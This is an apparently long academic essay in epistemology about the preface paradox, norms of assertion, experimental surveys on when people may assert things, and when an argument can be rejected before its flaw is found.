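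Hannes Leitgeb has suggested a milder version, in which an author usually believes only that most of his statements are true. This may describe many authors well, but it is less plausible for a bookkeeper who has checked each of 1,000 entries against its receipt and would defend any of them. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the preface paradox*, also denies that the author's rational beliefs conflict. Fragmentation is the idea that a person's beliefs form several separate bodies that need not be consistent with one another.

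Smith instead denies that justification is a matter of probability. On his theory, a person has justification for a claim if, given her evidence, its falsehood would be less normal than its truth, that is, would need more explanation. He calls this *normic support*. If the witness is wrong about Joe, there must be an explanation, such as a lie or a disguise, but if Joe was the one person who bought a ticket, no explanation is needed, since somebody did. Smith therefore denies that anyone has justification for believing that a given ticket will lose, a view he also defends in *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified*.

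On this theory, a person who has justification for each of several claims also has justification for all of them together. She has justification for whatever is true in all the most normal situations that fit her evidence. If s1 and s2 are each true in all of those situations, then "s1 and s2" is too, and the same goes for any number of claims.

In the preface case, Smith's theory has a consequence that is hard to accept. If the author has justification for believing each of his 1,000 statements, he also has justification for believing that the book contains no errors, however improbable that is. Smith accepts that we may sometimes have justification for believing something very unlikely. Littlejohn and Dutant (2020), in *Justification, Knowledge, and Normality*, object that the theory gives the wrong result about prefaces and is either too sceptical or too "externalist", making justification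 depend too much on facts outside the believer's point of view.

On Smith's theory, evidence gives normic support to a claim when the claim's being false, despite that evidence, would need special explanation. When the merchant's totals disagree, the ledger could be sound only if he had added wrongly, so he has normic support for "some entry is wrong". The inspector's certificate gives the same kind of support, because the box could contain no bad chip only if the inspector had lied or blundered. A failure rate alone does not give normic support. If a factory spoils one chip in a hundred at random, a machine with 1,000 of its chips almost certainly contains a bad one, but a machine with none would be lucky and would need no special explanation. Someone who accepts Smith's theory should therefore accept the merchant's charge and hesitate over one that rests on a failure rate alone.

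### Learning that exactly one claim is false

The preface also raises a problem about knowledge, which doesn't depend on any view of how probable a justified belief must be. In *Prefaces, Knowledge, and Questions*, Hong (2023) imagines that Xin fills a book with things she thinks she knows from perception, testimony and mathematical proof. She suspects that the book contains several mistakes. God then tells her that all but one of its claims are true, but doesn't say which one is false.

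Suppose there are 1,000 claims and the false one happens to be the last. Hong's argument relies on *closure*, the principle that whoever knows some claims is in a position to know whatever follows from them together. It goes as follows:

1. Suppose that, after hearing from God, Xin still knows the first 999 claims.
2. She also knows that exactly one of the 1,000 claims is false.
3. It follows from these together that claim 1,000 is false.
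4. By closure, she can work out that claim 1,000 is false.
5. But she can't. She believes claim 1,000, and nothing she has heard singles it out.
6. So she doesn't know all of the first 999 claims.

Even if each of these 999 beliefs is as well founded as possible, the conclusion is still that Xin's book contains at least one true claim that she does not know to be true.

Perhaps she knew all 1,000 claims beforehand and lost some of this knowledge when God told her that exactly one was false. Hong replies that the news should make her more confident of each claim. Suppose her beliefs were independent and each was 99 per cent probable. She should then have expected about ten mistakes. Now she knows there is only one, and each belief is equally likely to be the false one, so the probability of each rises to 99.9 per cent. If she had only three such beliefs, learning that exactly one was false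 would instead lower the probability of each to 2/3, and she might well no longer know any of them.

Hong therefore thinks that if Xin doesn't know all 999 claims afterwards, she didn't know them all before. He imagines asking 1,000 reliable friends whether they will come to his party. He expects a few to change their minds, and then learns that only one will. He argues that it would be strange if he could know that John is coming when he expects several friends to change their minds, but couldn't know it after learning that only one will.

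Anyone who wants to say that Xin knows nearly everything in her book has to reject some step, and Hong discusses the main options.

She could reject closure. Hong finds this very hard to accept and recalls Saul Kripke's joke of presenting a flawless deduction and then exclaiming that he had committed the fallacy of logical deduction. Someone who already agrees with Kyburg about justified belief may find it easier to accept, since the risks of error in fallible premises accumulate over a long deduction. But Kyburg's point doesn't automatically apply to knowledge, which, unlike a justified belief, can't be false.

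Another option is to say that Xin can work out which claim is false. This fits Timothy Williamson's view that a person's evidence is exactly what she knows. If Xin knows the 999 true claims, they are part of her evidence, and the probability that they are all true, given that evidence, is 1. She may not be able to tell that she knows them all, which would explain why modesty still seems wise. Hong objects that this view misdescribes ordinary evidence. Suppose Anne has seen 1,000 green emeralds, Bill has seen those and 1,000 more, and both know from this that all emeralds are green. Bill seems to have more evidence for this than Anne. But if everything they know is evidence, then the claim itself is part of the evidence each of them has, and no evidence for it could be stronger.

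Sean Donahue goes further and allows that someone can know the conjunction of her claims even though her total evidence points against it. On his view, she would be blameworthy for believing it, because people who form beliefs that way usually go wrong. Hong answers that we could then say the same about a man who believes the number of stars is odd because he likes odd numbers. If he happens to be right, we could say he knows it and blame him only for how he reached the belief.

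Hong concludes that we do not know a lot, a view he calls *Socraticism*. He softens it by making knowledge relative to a question. Roughly, Xin knows the true answer to a question if it is more than ten times as probable as the alternatives. If the question is whether claim 1 is true, she knows that it is, because it is 99 per cent likely to be true and 1 per cent likely to be false. The same goes for claim 2 if the question is about claim 2. But she does not know all 999 claims relative to any question, because they are too unlikely to all be true. If the claims are independent and each is 99 per cent probable, she can know at most nine of them together relative to a single question.

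This account preserves most of what we say about knowing individual claims, but it has problems. "Jill knows a lot about physics" is false if it means that she knows many things relative to one question. Hong replies that we normally mean something else, just as "every reporter went to a local bar" usually means a bar local to each reporter. The account also seems to count too much as knowledge in lottery cases. If a ticket will in fact lose, and its holder asks only whether it will lose, she meets the test for knowing that it will. Hong leaves open what determines which question applies.

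His argument threatens Xin's knowledge of the sound parts of her book, but not her knowledge that the book contains a mistake. None of the replies he considers denies that she learns this from God without learning where the mistake is. On his account, she can know it even before God speaks, as the answer to "does this book contain an error?", because if the book makes 1,000 independent claims, each 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance of at least one error is 99.996 per cent. If each claim is 99.9 per cent likely to be true, the chance is only 63 per cent, and she would not know.

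### Knowing that the coins won't all land the same way

Xin has God's word that there is a defect, but people who infer a defect usually know only that one is probable. *One or Two Puzzles about Knowledge Probability and Conditionals* (Schulz, 2021) describes a case in which a high probability seems to be enough for knowledge. Somebody tossed 1,000 fair coins yesterday, and in fact they didn't all land heads. It is natural to say that you know they didn't all land heads, so you know that at least one landed tails. But if nobody can know a claim she gives a probability of one-half or less, you can't know of any particular coin that it landed tails.

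If this is knowledge, then a person can sometimes know from the odds alone that a thing of a certain kind exists, without being able to identify one. That would challenge Smith's view that purely statistical evidence is not enough for justification.

In *Knowing Against the Odds*, Dorr, Goodman and Hawthorne show that such knowledge has a strange consequence. They imagine 1,000 fair coins in a row. Someone will flip them in order, stopping at the first heads. In fact, the second coin will land heads. Before the flipping starts, you seem to know that coin 1,000 will stay unflipped, because that person would reach it only if the first 999 all landed tails.

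You don't know that coin 1 will stay unflipped, since he is about to flip it. So there must be a first coin that you know he won't flip. Suppose it is coin 31. You then know that coin 30 won't land tails, because if it did, he would flip coin 31. But coin 30 is a fair coin, and for all you know, he will flip it.

Dorr and colleagues accept this result. It is less absurd than it sounds, because he will reach coin 30 only if the first 29 land tails, which has a chance of less than 1 in 500 million. Rothschild and Spectre reach a similar conclusion in *At the threshold of knowledge*, starting from the view that knowing a claim requires a high enough rational credence in it.

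The alternative is to deny that you know coin 1,000 will stay unflipped. Dorr and colleagues argue that this would require us to deny much of our ordinary knowledge of the future. Suppose a maple loses all its leaves each winter. If we know anything about the future, we know that a particular leaf on it will be gone by February. But suppose also that in any given hour, the leaf will very probably survive if it is still on the tree. The leaf is then like the coins, with an hour in place of each flip, so someone who denies knowledge in one case should deny it in the other.

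Dorr and colleagues do not think that truth and a known high probability are always enough for knowledge. Suppose the first 999 coins land tails and coin 1,000 lands heads. It was true, and extremely probable, that the coins wouldn't all land tails, but Dorr and colleagues find it implausible that anyone knew this in advance. They support this with a *margin for error* principle: if a sequence differs from the actual one in only one flip, then for all you know beforehand, that sequence will occur.

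If we extend this principle to defects, whether a person knows that a defect exists would depend on how many there are, which she can't check until she finds them. Suppose a machine has 1,000 parts, each independently good or bad at a known rate, and exactly one is bad. This machine differs in only one part from a machine with no defects, so nobody could know from the rates alone that it is defective. If 20 parts were bad, the same evidence might amount to knowledge.

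Smith denies that high probability alone can justify a belief. In *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness*, he asks whether anyone is justified in believing that 100 fair coins won't all land heads. Most people are inclined to say yes, but 100 heads is exactly as probable as any other particular sequence, and most people would not rule out a particular ordinary-looking mixture of heads and tails in advance. Smith tentatively concludes that we should not rule out any sequence, including 100 heads.

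He defends this with another lottery. The organisers assign each possible sequence of 100 coin flips to a different ticket, then flip a coin 100 times to choose the winner. More than 90 per cent of the sequences contain between 42 and 58 heads, so some philosophers would let a ticket holder believe that the result will fall in that range. If her ticket has 59 heads and her friend's has 58, that belief implies that her ticket will lose and his might win. She should therefore pay him to swap, even though the two tickets have the same chance of winning.

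This is a strong argument against treating such a belief as settled when choosing between tickets. It less clearly rules out the belief when nobody is betting on a single sequence. Smith also acknowledges that his view may apply more widely than he would like, because random noise in a thermometer or weighing scale behaves much like a series of coin flips. If we can't rule out 100 heads, we may struggle to explain how a thermometer reading justifies a belief about the temperature.

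His view still allows beliefs about probabilities. A ticket holder may believe that 100 heads is extremely unlikely, though not that it won't happen. A manufacturer who knows only his supplier's failure rate could likewise believe "this machine almost certainly contains a bad chip", but not "this machine contains a bad chip". Either belief gives him the same reason to test the machine before he sells it, but a customer who hears the second statement may assume that the manufacturer has found something wrong with the machine.

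## What a speaker commits to by saying that something is defective

If a manufacturer says "this machine contains a bad chip" when he has only calculated the odds from a failure rate, his customer may feel misled, even if the machine does contain one. Her complaint is that he didn't have good enough grounds to say so. Philosophers call a rule about what a speaker needs in order to assert something a *norm of assertion*, and much of the recent debate goes back to a strict rule that Timothy Williamson defended in 1996.

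### Four rules for assertion

Kneer, in *The norm of assertion* (2018), lists the four rules that dominate the debate. In each, p stands for whatever the speaker asserts.

- *Knowledge:* assert p only if you know p. This is Williamson's rule.
- *Truth:* assert p only if p is true. Matthew Weiner defends this.
- *Justified belief:* assert p only if you have good enough reasons to believe it. Jennifer Lackey, Igor Douven and Jonathan Kvanvig defend versions of this.
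- *Belief:* assert p only if you believe it. Kent Bach defends this.

Turri, in *The test of truth* (2013), compares the rules of assertion to the rules of chess. A player may have an excellent reason to move a rook diagonally, such as a threat of torture, but the move is still against the rules. Kvanvig's *Norms of Assertion* likewise notes that all sides of the debate would let a speaker break the norm to save a life. An engineer who suspects that a lift cable is about to snap can shout that the lift is broken, even if the evidence is far too weak for an inspection report.

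Suppose a man says "this ledger is wrong" and believes it, but can't name a wrong entry. Whether he follows each rule depends on the rest of the story:

| Rule | The totals differ and the ledger is wrong | He slipped while adding and the ledger is right | He has no evidence but the ledger happens to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | follows it | follows it | follows it |
| Justified belief | follows it | follows it | breaks it |
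| Truth | follows it | breaks it | follows it |
| Knowledge | follows it | breaks it | breaks it |

The truth rule has the oddest results, because a careful speaker who makes a mistake breaks it, while one who guesses correctly follows it. Its defenders can add that a speaker acts reasonably only if he has good reason to think he is following the rule.

None of the four rules requires him to name the wrong entry. He asserts only that some entry is wrong, so that is all he has to know or have reason to believe. A rule with the witness requirement would let a speaker assert that some part is defective only if he knew a particular part to be defective. Under the same rule for other existential claims, a woman could not say that someone had stolen her bicycle until she could name the thief.

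One argument for the knowledge rule also counts against the witness requirement. Turri points out that "the ledger is wrong, but I don't know that it is" sounds inconsistent, although both halves could be true. The knowledge rule explains this. To assert the whole sentence properly, the speaker would have to know the first half, and then the second half would be false. But "the ledger is wrong, but I don't know where" sounds normal. If a speaker had to know where the mistake was to say there was one, this sentence should sound inconsistent too.

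### "Your ticket lost"

Williamson also used a lottery example to argue for the knowledge rule. The organisers have drawn the winning ticket but not yet announced it. A friend who knows only that you hold one ticket in a million tells you, "Your ticket lost." He is right, but you would have reason to complain if you learned that he was relying only on the odds, because he spoke as if he had heard the result. You would have the same complaint even if the organisers had sold ten million tickets.

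The friend believed his remark, which was true and more probable than most things people say. A rule that required only truth, or only high probability, would permit the remark, but the knowledge rule forbids it, since most people deny that he knew the ticket had lost.

Defenders of the other rules can also explain the complaint. Those who accept the justified-belief rule can agree with Smith that odds alone don't justify believing that a ticket will lose, and conclude that the friend broke the rule. Weiner attributes the complaint to what the remark suggests. You already know that your ticket very probably lost, so you assume that anyone who bothers to tell you has heard some news.

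Anyone who calls a system defective because of a base rate is in the friend's position. Suppose 99 in 100 cars of some model leave the factory with a fault. A neighbour who knows only this and says "your car is faulty" sounds as if he has seen it stall. The merchant with unequal totals is in a better position because he has checked the ledger itself.

A flat statement based only on odds is sometimes proper, though. Few people would object if someone said that the 1,000 coins tossed yesterday didn't all land heads. The hearer can tell that the speaker is relying on the odds, whereas the friend and the neighbour mislead their hearers about their evidence. The neighbour could avoid this by saying "nearly all these cars have a fault, so yours must have one", although "must" still sounds a little strong.

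### Errors that are "bound to be" there

Kim argues that authors are not justified in believing that their books contain mistakes, and cites how they write about those mistakes as evidence. Makinson's author says that there will "inevitably" be mistakes, and others say that there are "undoubtedly" or "bound to be" some. According to Kim, authors never write simply "this book contains errors", which would sound wrong. This is puzzling because "there are undoubtedly errors" looks like the stronger claim, so an author who can make it should also be able to say simply that the book contains errors.

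Kim's solution is that these words need not express certainty. Someone who half recognises a song may say "surely I've heard that somewhere". Kim treats "surely" as an *evidential*, an expression that marks where a speaker got her information. In Wintu, a language of northern California, for example, a man can add a marker to "I am drunk" to show that he only heard this from other people. In the cases that interest Kim, the source marked by "surely" is evidence that the speaker believes exists but doesn't have and can't describe.

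In Kim's main example, a speaker calls a theory false without identifying what is wrong with it. Sue, a physics student, is praising quantum mechanics. Her fellow student Bill replies that surely it is false, because there is bound to be some phenomenon it can't account for. Kim thinks it would be very odd for Bill to say flatly that quantum mechanics is false, since he is no expert and can't point to any evidence. By saying "surely", Bill asks Sue to accept the claim anyway, on the understanding that the evidence exists.

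Kim gives two reasons why this kind of evidence doesn't justify a belief. People don't trust an informant who has nothing else to offer. It also doesn't respond properly to new evidence. However much Bill reads about the successes of quantum mechanics, he can go on saying that it is surely false, because he has never said what he expects to find. Kim's argument about authors then runs as follows:

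1. It is reasonable for an author to say that there are surely errors in her book, but not to say flatly that there are errors in it.
2. The simplest explanation is that she doesn't have enough evidence for the flat claim.
3. So she is not justified in believing that her book contains errors.

The flat claim may instead sound wrong because it suggests that the author knows where the errors are, which would leave readers wondering why she didn't correct them. Philosophers of language call such a suggestion an *implicature*, and a speaker can usually cancel one by adding a few words. For example, "This book contains errors, but I don't know where they are" sounds fine. If the flat claim were improper because the author had no evidence for it, the extra words shouldn't help, since they don't give her any evidence.

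Kim accepts that the longer statement is reasonable but denies that it shows the belief is justified. Bill could also say that there is a phenomenon quantum mechanics can't explain, though he doesn't know what it is. In Kim's view, Bill would then be admitting that he lacks the relevant evidence, and authors have the same kind of evidence as Bill.

This answer seems to assume that only a known error is evidence of error. The merchant can say "there's a mistake in this ledger, but I don't know where" and show the clerk the totals as evidence. Bill has no evidence to offer in place of the missing phenomenon. An author whose last ten books all needed corrections does have evidence, even if it is weaker than the merchant's totals.

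Kim's answer also conflicts with a principle he uses to set up the paradox. He says that, on most proposed norms, a speaker who reasonably asserts something is justified in believing it. "This book contains errors, but I don't know where they are" includes the unqualified claim that the book contains errors. If the author can reasonably assert the whole sentence, the principle implies that she is justified in believing that part. To avoid this, Kim would have to deny that the whole sentence is reasonable to assert or give up the principle.

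Kim gives another reason why the flat claim sounds wrong. People who say that their earlier claims were mistaken are usually taking them back, and an author can't sensibly take back claims she is only about to make. This explanation could hold however much evidence of error she has. If it is right, the flat claim should sound normal when it is about someone else's work. That seems to be the case, since a reviewer can write "this book contains errors" without sounding odd, although readers will expect him to have found some.

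Kim concedes that if an author's record counts as statistical evidence of error, the preface paradox may disappear or turn into a version of the lottery paradox. He agrees with Sharon Ryan that nobody is justified in believing that a given lottery ticket will lose, so the author would then have to give up believing each statement in her book. But he doubts that the two paradoxes are the same, because we can't assess a historian's claims the way we assess lottery tickets. In a lottery, we can measure the risk that any one ticket will win, we know how to combine these risks, and we are certain that some ticket will win.

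A manufacturer's case may be closer to the lottery than to the historian's. If he tracks the failure rate of his chips and knows how their failures are related, he can measure the risks and combine them. An inspector's certificate would also make him certain that the box contains a bad chip. He loses little by giving up the outright belief that each chip is good, because he needed only a probability for each.

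### "How do you know?" and "What is wrong with it?"

A hearer can respond to "this machine is defective" by asking "how do you know?" or "what is wrong with it?" Turri counts the first question as evidence for the knowledge rule, since it is natural if people who assert something present themselves as knowing it. The second question is also natural, so someone could argue by the same reasoning that people who call a machine defective present themselves as able to name the defect.

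A speaker who says that something is defective should be able to give a reason for thinking so, but she doesn't have to identify the defect. Suppose a driver tells a mechanic that her brakes are faulty. If he asks how she knows and she has no reason to give, he can ignore the claim. If he asks what is wrong with them, she might say, "I don't know, but the pedal went to the floor twice this morning." That doesn't identify the fault, but it gives him more reason to believe her. Similarly, a woman who says that someone has stolen her bicycle doesn't have to withdraw the claim when she can't say who did it.

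A speaker should therefore be able to answer "how do you know?", or at least "what makes you think so?". Kneer and Marsili, in *The truth about assertion and retraction*, report strong disagreement among philosophers about whether conversational patterns like these favour the knowledge rule or one of its rivals. The weaker question is enough here, because it distinguishes the merchant from the idle accuser. An expert with only a bad feeling about a design can answer it if he can point to a record of such feelings being right.

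Naming the defect is often the best way to answer "how do you know?", and sometimes the only way. A reviewer who says he has found the false step in a proof claims to know which step it is, so he must be able to identify it. A customer who wants a particular part replaced must say which part, because the mechanic can't do the job otherwise. Both have gone beyond saying that something is defective.

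### What ordinary speakers accept

Several researchers have used surveys to find out which rule people follow. Turri recruited 66 people in the United States online and told them about Maria, who owns too many watches to remember. She keeps an inventory, which she knows is extremely accurate but not perfect. A guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory lists one. When the story added that the inventory was wrong, over 80 per cent of participants said she should not tell her guest that she had one, compared with 3 per cent when the inventory was right. Maria's evidence was the same in both versions, so Turri concluded that people expect assertions to be true.

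Kneer got nearly the opposite result with other stories. In one, June reads the time from a station clock that stopped weeks ago and is more than an hour wrong. Kneer divided 337 American participants among several versions of this story. Of those who read the version with the wrong time, 65 per cent said June should tell her friend the time on the clock. Of these readers, 85 per cent of those asked whether doing so was "permitted" or "appropriate" said it was.

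In another experiment, Kneer asked 149 people about Carlos, who tells a woman at an airport that the Paris flight leaves from gate 24. When Carlos had read this on the departures board, 93 per cent approved of his saying it. When he had only a hunch, 16 per cent approved, although 85 per cent agreed that he believed it. *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (Kneer, 2021) reports two similar experiments with 1,091 participants. In the first, a man says that his colleague drives an American car, unaware that she has just changed to a German one. The second repeats the airport story.

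| Country | Approved of a false claim with good evidence | Approved of a claim based on a hunch |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 12% |
| Germany | 75% | 7% |
| Japan | 83% | 2% |

These results fit the justified-belief rule. Marsili and Wiegmann (2021), in *Should I say that?*, suggest why Turri's results did not. "Should Maria say that she has the watch?" can be about what a rule allows or about what would serve her aims, and saying something false would presumably not serve them. According to Kneer and Marsili's review, most participants in a repeat of the Maria study said their answers were about her aims. When Marsili and Wiegmann changed the story so that people took the question to be about a rule, most approved of the false claim. The word "should" can't fully explain the difference, though, because Kneer also asked what the speaker "should" say in the car story, and at least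 three-quarters of participants in each country approved.

Turri argues that people who approve of a false claim may only be excusing it. He told participants about Doreen, whose faulty speedometer shows 55 miles per hour when she is driving at 60 in a 55 zone. All the participants he counted agreed that she was over the limit, but only 49 per cent said her speed was in any sense incorrect. The figure was 46 per cent for a man who says there is a rare coin in his library just after a thief has taken it. Kneer and Marsili reply that excuses seem to sway only about half of participants, while far more than half often approve of false claims. They add that when Marsili and Wiegmann let people answer that the speaker had broken a rule inadvertently, almost nobody chose that answer.

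Turri repeated the Maria study in *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, after critics suggested that people had disapproved because the story called the inventory imperfect. Among the 210 participants, 93 per cent said Maria should tell her guest that she has the watch when the inventory was right, and 19 per cent said so when it was wrong. Leaving out the remark about imperfection made no difference.

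He then asked 399 people either whether Maria's evidence justified her in thinking that she had the watch or whether it justified her in saying so. Some chose between "does justify" and "does not justify". When the inventory was wrong, 71 per cent of those asked about thinking said the evidence did justify her, compared with 40 per cent of those asked about saying. Others chose between "actually does justify" and "only seems to justify", and the corresponding figures were 20 and 10 per cent. If people set a higher standard for speech than for belief, someone could be justified in believing that a system is defective before she is entitled to say so.

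These studies don't test the witness requirement, because each speaker asserts a particular fact about a watch, a car or a departure gate, and none says that something is wrong without knowing what. Maria's case comes closest. She knows that her inventory isn't perfect, but the researchers didn't ask participants whether she could say that it contained a mistake somewhere. They also didn't compare a failure in one system with the failure rate of similar systems. The responses to Carlos suggest that most people would reject an unqualified claim that something is defective if it were based only on a hunch. A direct test could use two versions of the merchant's story, one in which he has found the wrong entry and one in which he has only the unequal totals.

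### "Defective", "probably defective" and "I cannot certify it"

In another of Turri's experiments, 116 people chose Maria's answer from seven options, ranging from "I definitely do have one" to "I definitely don't have one". The most common choice was the plain "I do have one" when the inventory was right, and "I probably do have one" when it was wrong. Turri notes that the "probably" answer can be true even if she doesn't own the watch, because her evidence makes it probable that she does.

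A speaker who can't name a defect can hedge in the same way, or say only that she can't vouch for the system. Suppose an auditor certifies a ledger only if the chance of a mistake is below 1 per cent. As before, 20 per cent of ledgers like this one contain a mistake, and a second clerk has leafed through the ledger.

| What the auditor has learned | Her credence that the ledger is wrong | The most she can say |
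|---|---|---|
| The clerk noticed nothing | 0.1 | "I cannot certify it" |
| The clerk says that something looks off | 0.6 | "It is probably wrong" |
| The totals differ, and a recount agrees | close to 1 | "It is wrong" |

If the ledger later turns out to be sound, "it is wrong" was false. "It is probably wrong" may still have been true on the evidence she had, and "I cannot certify it" was certainly true. Mandelkern and Dorst argue in *Assertion is Weak* that assertion requires only belief in the everyday sense of "I think so", which is much weaker than knowledge. If they are right, a credence of 0.6 might sometimes be enough for her to say "it is wrong".

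Weaker statements can mislead too. An auditor who says "I cannot certify it" after a month with the books seems to have found a problem, so if she just hasn't seen the receipts, she should say so. The merchant whose totals differ would understate his case by telling the clerk that there is "probably" a mistake. Kim points out that it would be strange to submit a job application and say that it probably contains errors, because anyone who thinks so should check it again. The remark would be more reasonable from an author who has already checked her book several times.

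A safety reviewer who raises a vague doubt about an assurance case commits herself only to saying that she cannot certify the system. If she wants the owners of a machine already in use to switch it off because it is defective, she has to make one of the stronger claims and be ready to explain how she knows it.

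## Rejecting an argument or a measurement before its flaw is found

A pupil who sees the following proof for the first time can be sure that it contains a mistake before she finds one. Let x = 1. Then:

1. x² = x (multiply both sides by x).
2. x² − 1 = x − 1 (subtract 1 from both sides).
3. (x + 1)(x − 1) = x − 1 (factorise the left side).
4. x + 1 = 1 (divide both sides by x − 1).
5. x = 0 (subtract 1 from both sides).

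But x is 1, so 1 = 0. The mistake is in step 4, which divides by x − 1. Since x − 1 is 0, that division has no meaning. The pupil may never notice this, but she can tell that some step is wrong because she knows that 1 is not 0.

An argument is defective if it has a false premise or a step that doesn't follow. A false conclusion is a failure, like the unequal totals in the merchant's ledger.

### Conclusions that can't be true

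Zeno of Elea argued in the fifth century BC that nothing can move, and people could reasonably reject his conclusion before anyone found a flaw in the argument. To cross a room, he said, a walker must cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on without end, and nobody can finish an endless series of tasks. Mathematicians can now show that 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to exactly 1, but philosophers still disagree about whether this fully answers Zeno.

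The paradox of the heap assumes that one grain of sand isn't a heap, and that adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one. Applying the second premise often enough implies that a million grains aren't a heap either. Nearly everyone rejects this conclusion, but philosophers still give many incompatible accounts of where the argument goes wrong.

An engineer can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without finding its flaw, because a machine that did work forever without a source of energy would violate the conservation of energy. In one old design, weights on hinged arms swing outwards on one side of a wheel, which seems to make that side always pull harder. The flaw is that more of the weights are on the other side at any moment, closer to the axle. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop examining perpetual motion machines.

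The philosopher G. E. Moore used this kind of reasoning against scepticism. He held that he was more certain that he had a hand than of any premise in a sceptical argument that he didn't know he had one. Fantl's *The Limitations of the Open Mind* says that Moore was inclined to think he had found the false premise in Bertrand Russell's version of the argument, but didn't much care where it failed.

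A person can reasonably reject a valid argument without knowing which premise is false. If the premises are all true, the conclusion is true too, so the premises can't be more likely to all be true than the conclusion is. Small doubts about many premises can add up, as they do for the statements in a long book, so no single premise has to look doubtful. The heap argument uses its second premise almost a million times, so the doubt about each use can be tiny.

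By the same rule, a sceptic who is more certain of Russell's premises than of having a hand should accept the argument. Moore's reasoning therefore depends on already having better grounds to reject the conclusion than to accept all the premises together, and it doesn't supply those grounds.

### When every step looks right

Everyone accepts this reasoning for 1 = 0. Fantl argues that it also applies to disputed questions in science, politics and religion. He calls an argument *apparently flawless* to a person if she has spent time on it, finds each step compelling and has at most a vague hunch about where it might go wrong. He thinks a person can sometimes still know something after meeting an apparently flawless argument against it, even if she doesn't become any less confident.

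He asks whether it would be a greater miracle for a well-supported belief to be wrong or for a clever person to have invented a misleading argument he can't fault. He says the second happens to him "all the time". Thomas Kelly, whom Fantl quotes, describes this as looking for the best explanation of one's failure to find a flaw. If the best explanation is one's own limited ability, one should keep the belief, which Kelly considers a modest kind of dogmatism.

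How confidently you can reject an argument before finding its flaw depends on how often you miss flaws. Suppose a conclusion has a 1 per cent chance of being true before you hear a proof of it. Proofs of true conclusions look flawless to you 90 per cent of the time, and proofs of false ones 20 per cent of the time. Of 1,000 such proofs, 10 have true conclusions, and 9 of these look flawless. The other 990 have false conclusions, and 198 of these look flawless. So 198 of the 207 proofs that look flawless, or about 96 per cent, have a false conclusion and therefore a flaw.

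The result changes a great deal for someone who rarely misses a flaw:

| Share of proofs of false conclusions that look flawless to you | Chance that the conclusion is false, after a proof looks flawless |
|---|---|
| 20% | 96% |
| 1% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 10% |

An expert who misses one flaw in a thousand should give up her belief if she can find no flaw in a single proof against it, but an amateur, who misses far more, should hardly change his mind.

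According to Fantl, you can still know something after meeting an argument against it that looks flawless to you, if it would be unsurprising for the argument to look that way even if it were misleading. He thinks this is often the case when the argument uses methods or kinds of evidence that you lack the training to judge. For example, someone who knows little statistics shouldn't be surprised if she can't find a flaw in a statistical case for psychic powers. If she already knew, for reasons she can judge, that there are no such powers, she may still know it.

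This seems to reward ignorance. Fantl replies that far fewer misleading arguments seem flawless to experts, and that one that does should worry an expert more than a layman. His condition also doesn't let a layman dismiss climate science because he can't follow the data. Most people can judge whether a large body of specialists agree, and the specialists' testimony is itself evidence.

Fantl admits that the condition can't explain why we may dismiss proofs that 1 = 0, since most of us are competent in elementary algebra. We can probably dismiss them because no proof, however good it looked, could be as certain as the claim that 1 is not 0.

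Fantl also discusses an apparent counterexample. A surgeon tells you that you have a broken bone in your wrist. Later, you see your X-ray on another doctor's desk with a note reading "No visible fracture", and you can't see a fracture either. You aren't trained to read X-rays, but it seems that you no longer know the bone is broken, and Fantl agrees. You wouldn't have expected to find evidence like this if the bone were broken, so finding it counts against the surgeon's diagnosis, whether or not you can assess it. It would count for much less if you had known that this doctor worked for your employer and would produce such evidence even if the bone were broken.

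### The charge of dogmatism

A puzzle usually attributed to Saul Kripke suggests that this reasoning permits too much. Suppose you know that Tom stole a book. Any evidence that he didn't is evidence for something false, so you know in advance that it is misleading. It seems to follow that you may ignore all such evidence, including a witness who swears that Tom was abroad that day.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman replied that new evidence can change what you know. Before the witness speaks, you know that any evidence in Tom's favour is misleading. After she speaks, you may no longer know that he stole the book, and then you have no reason to dismiss what she said.

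Roy Sorensen gives a similar solution using the idea of *junk knowledge*. You may know now that if a witness clears Tom, she is mistaken. But you can't use this conditional to conclude that a particular witness is mistaken, because learning that she has cleared Tom takes away your reason for believing the conditional. *Rational Humility and Other Epistemic Killjoys* (Vavova 2010) defends the much broader view that most of what we know is junk, because we can't reason with it to gain more knowledge.

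Fantl thinks his own view is compatible with Harman's reply. You had no reason to expect a witness who would clear Tom, but on a controversial question you should already expect clever arguments on the other side, so you learn little from finding one. Fantl discusses a less optimistic view from the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, who imagines someone returning to an economic question after fifteen years and finding thousands of unread search results. Ballantyne thinks a belief can rarely stay rational in that position.

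Moore's reasoning becomes dogmatic if a person treats every new argument as though it were the first. In the example above, one flawless-looking proof lowers the chance that the conclusion is false from 99 to 96 per cent. A second, independent proof lowers it to 83 per cent, and a third to 52 per cent. Someone who dismisses each proof by returning to the original 99 per cent is ignoring evidence. However, three proofs that rely on the same doubtful premise aren't independent and should count for little more than one.

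### Doubts about one's own reasoning

The undetected flaw may also be in the person who is reasoning. In an example from David Christensen, which Fantl retells, someone solves a simple logic puzzle and then learns that she has taken a drug. The drug impairs 80 per cent of people, who then nearly always get such puzzles wrong without noticing. She is immune but does not know it, and her answer follows from the facts of the puzzle. Christensen holds that she should still become much less confident. If immune people always get the puzzle right, then as far as she can tell, her answer has only about a 20 per cent chance of being correct.

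She has good reason to think her reasoning contains a mistake, but she can't point to one. Checking her work won't help much, since the drug would affect the checking too.

Vavova explains what is wrong with answering as Moore did: "My answer is right, so the drug can't have affected me." In her example, an experimenter uses subliminal images to incline half the subjects towards one reading of some climate data. The other half see no such images and draw the opposite conclusion. A subject who learns this, but not which group he was in, can't reason that because the ice caps are melting and he believes they are, he must have been in the unaffected group. To dismiss the worry that the images influenced him, he needs a reason that doesn't depend on his belief about the ice caps or on the data behind it. The experimenter has such a reason, because she knows that she didn't see the images.

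The pupil who rejects the proof that 1 = 0 does rely on the belief that the proof attacks. I think her case differs from the subject's because the proof gives her no reason to suspect that she formed that belief unreliably, whereas the experimenter's letter gives the subject that kind of reason.

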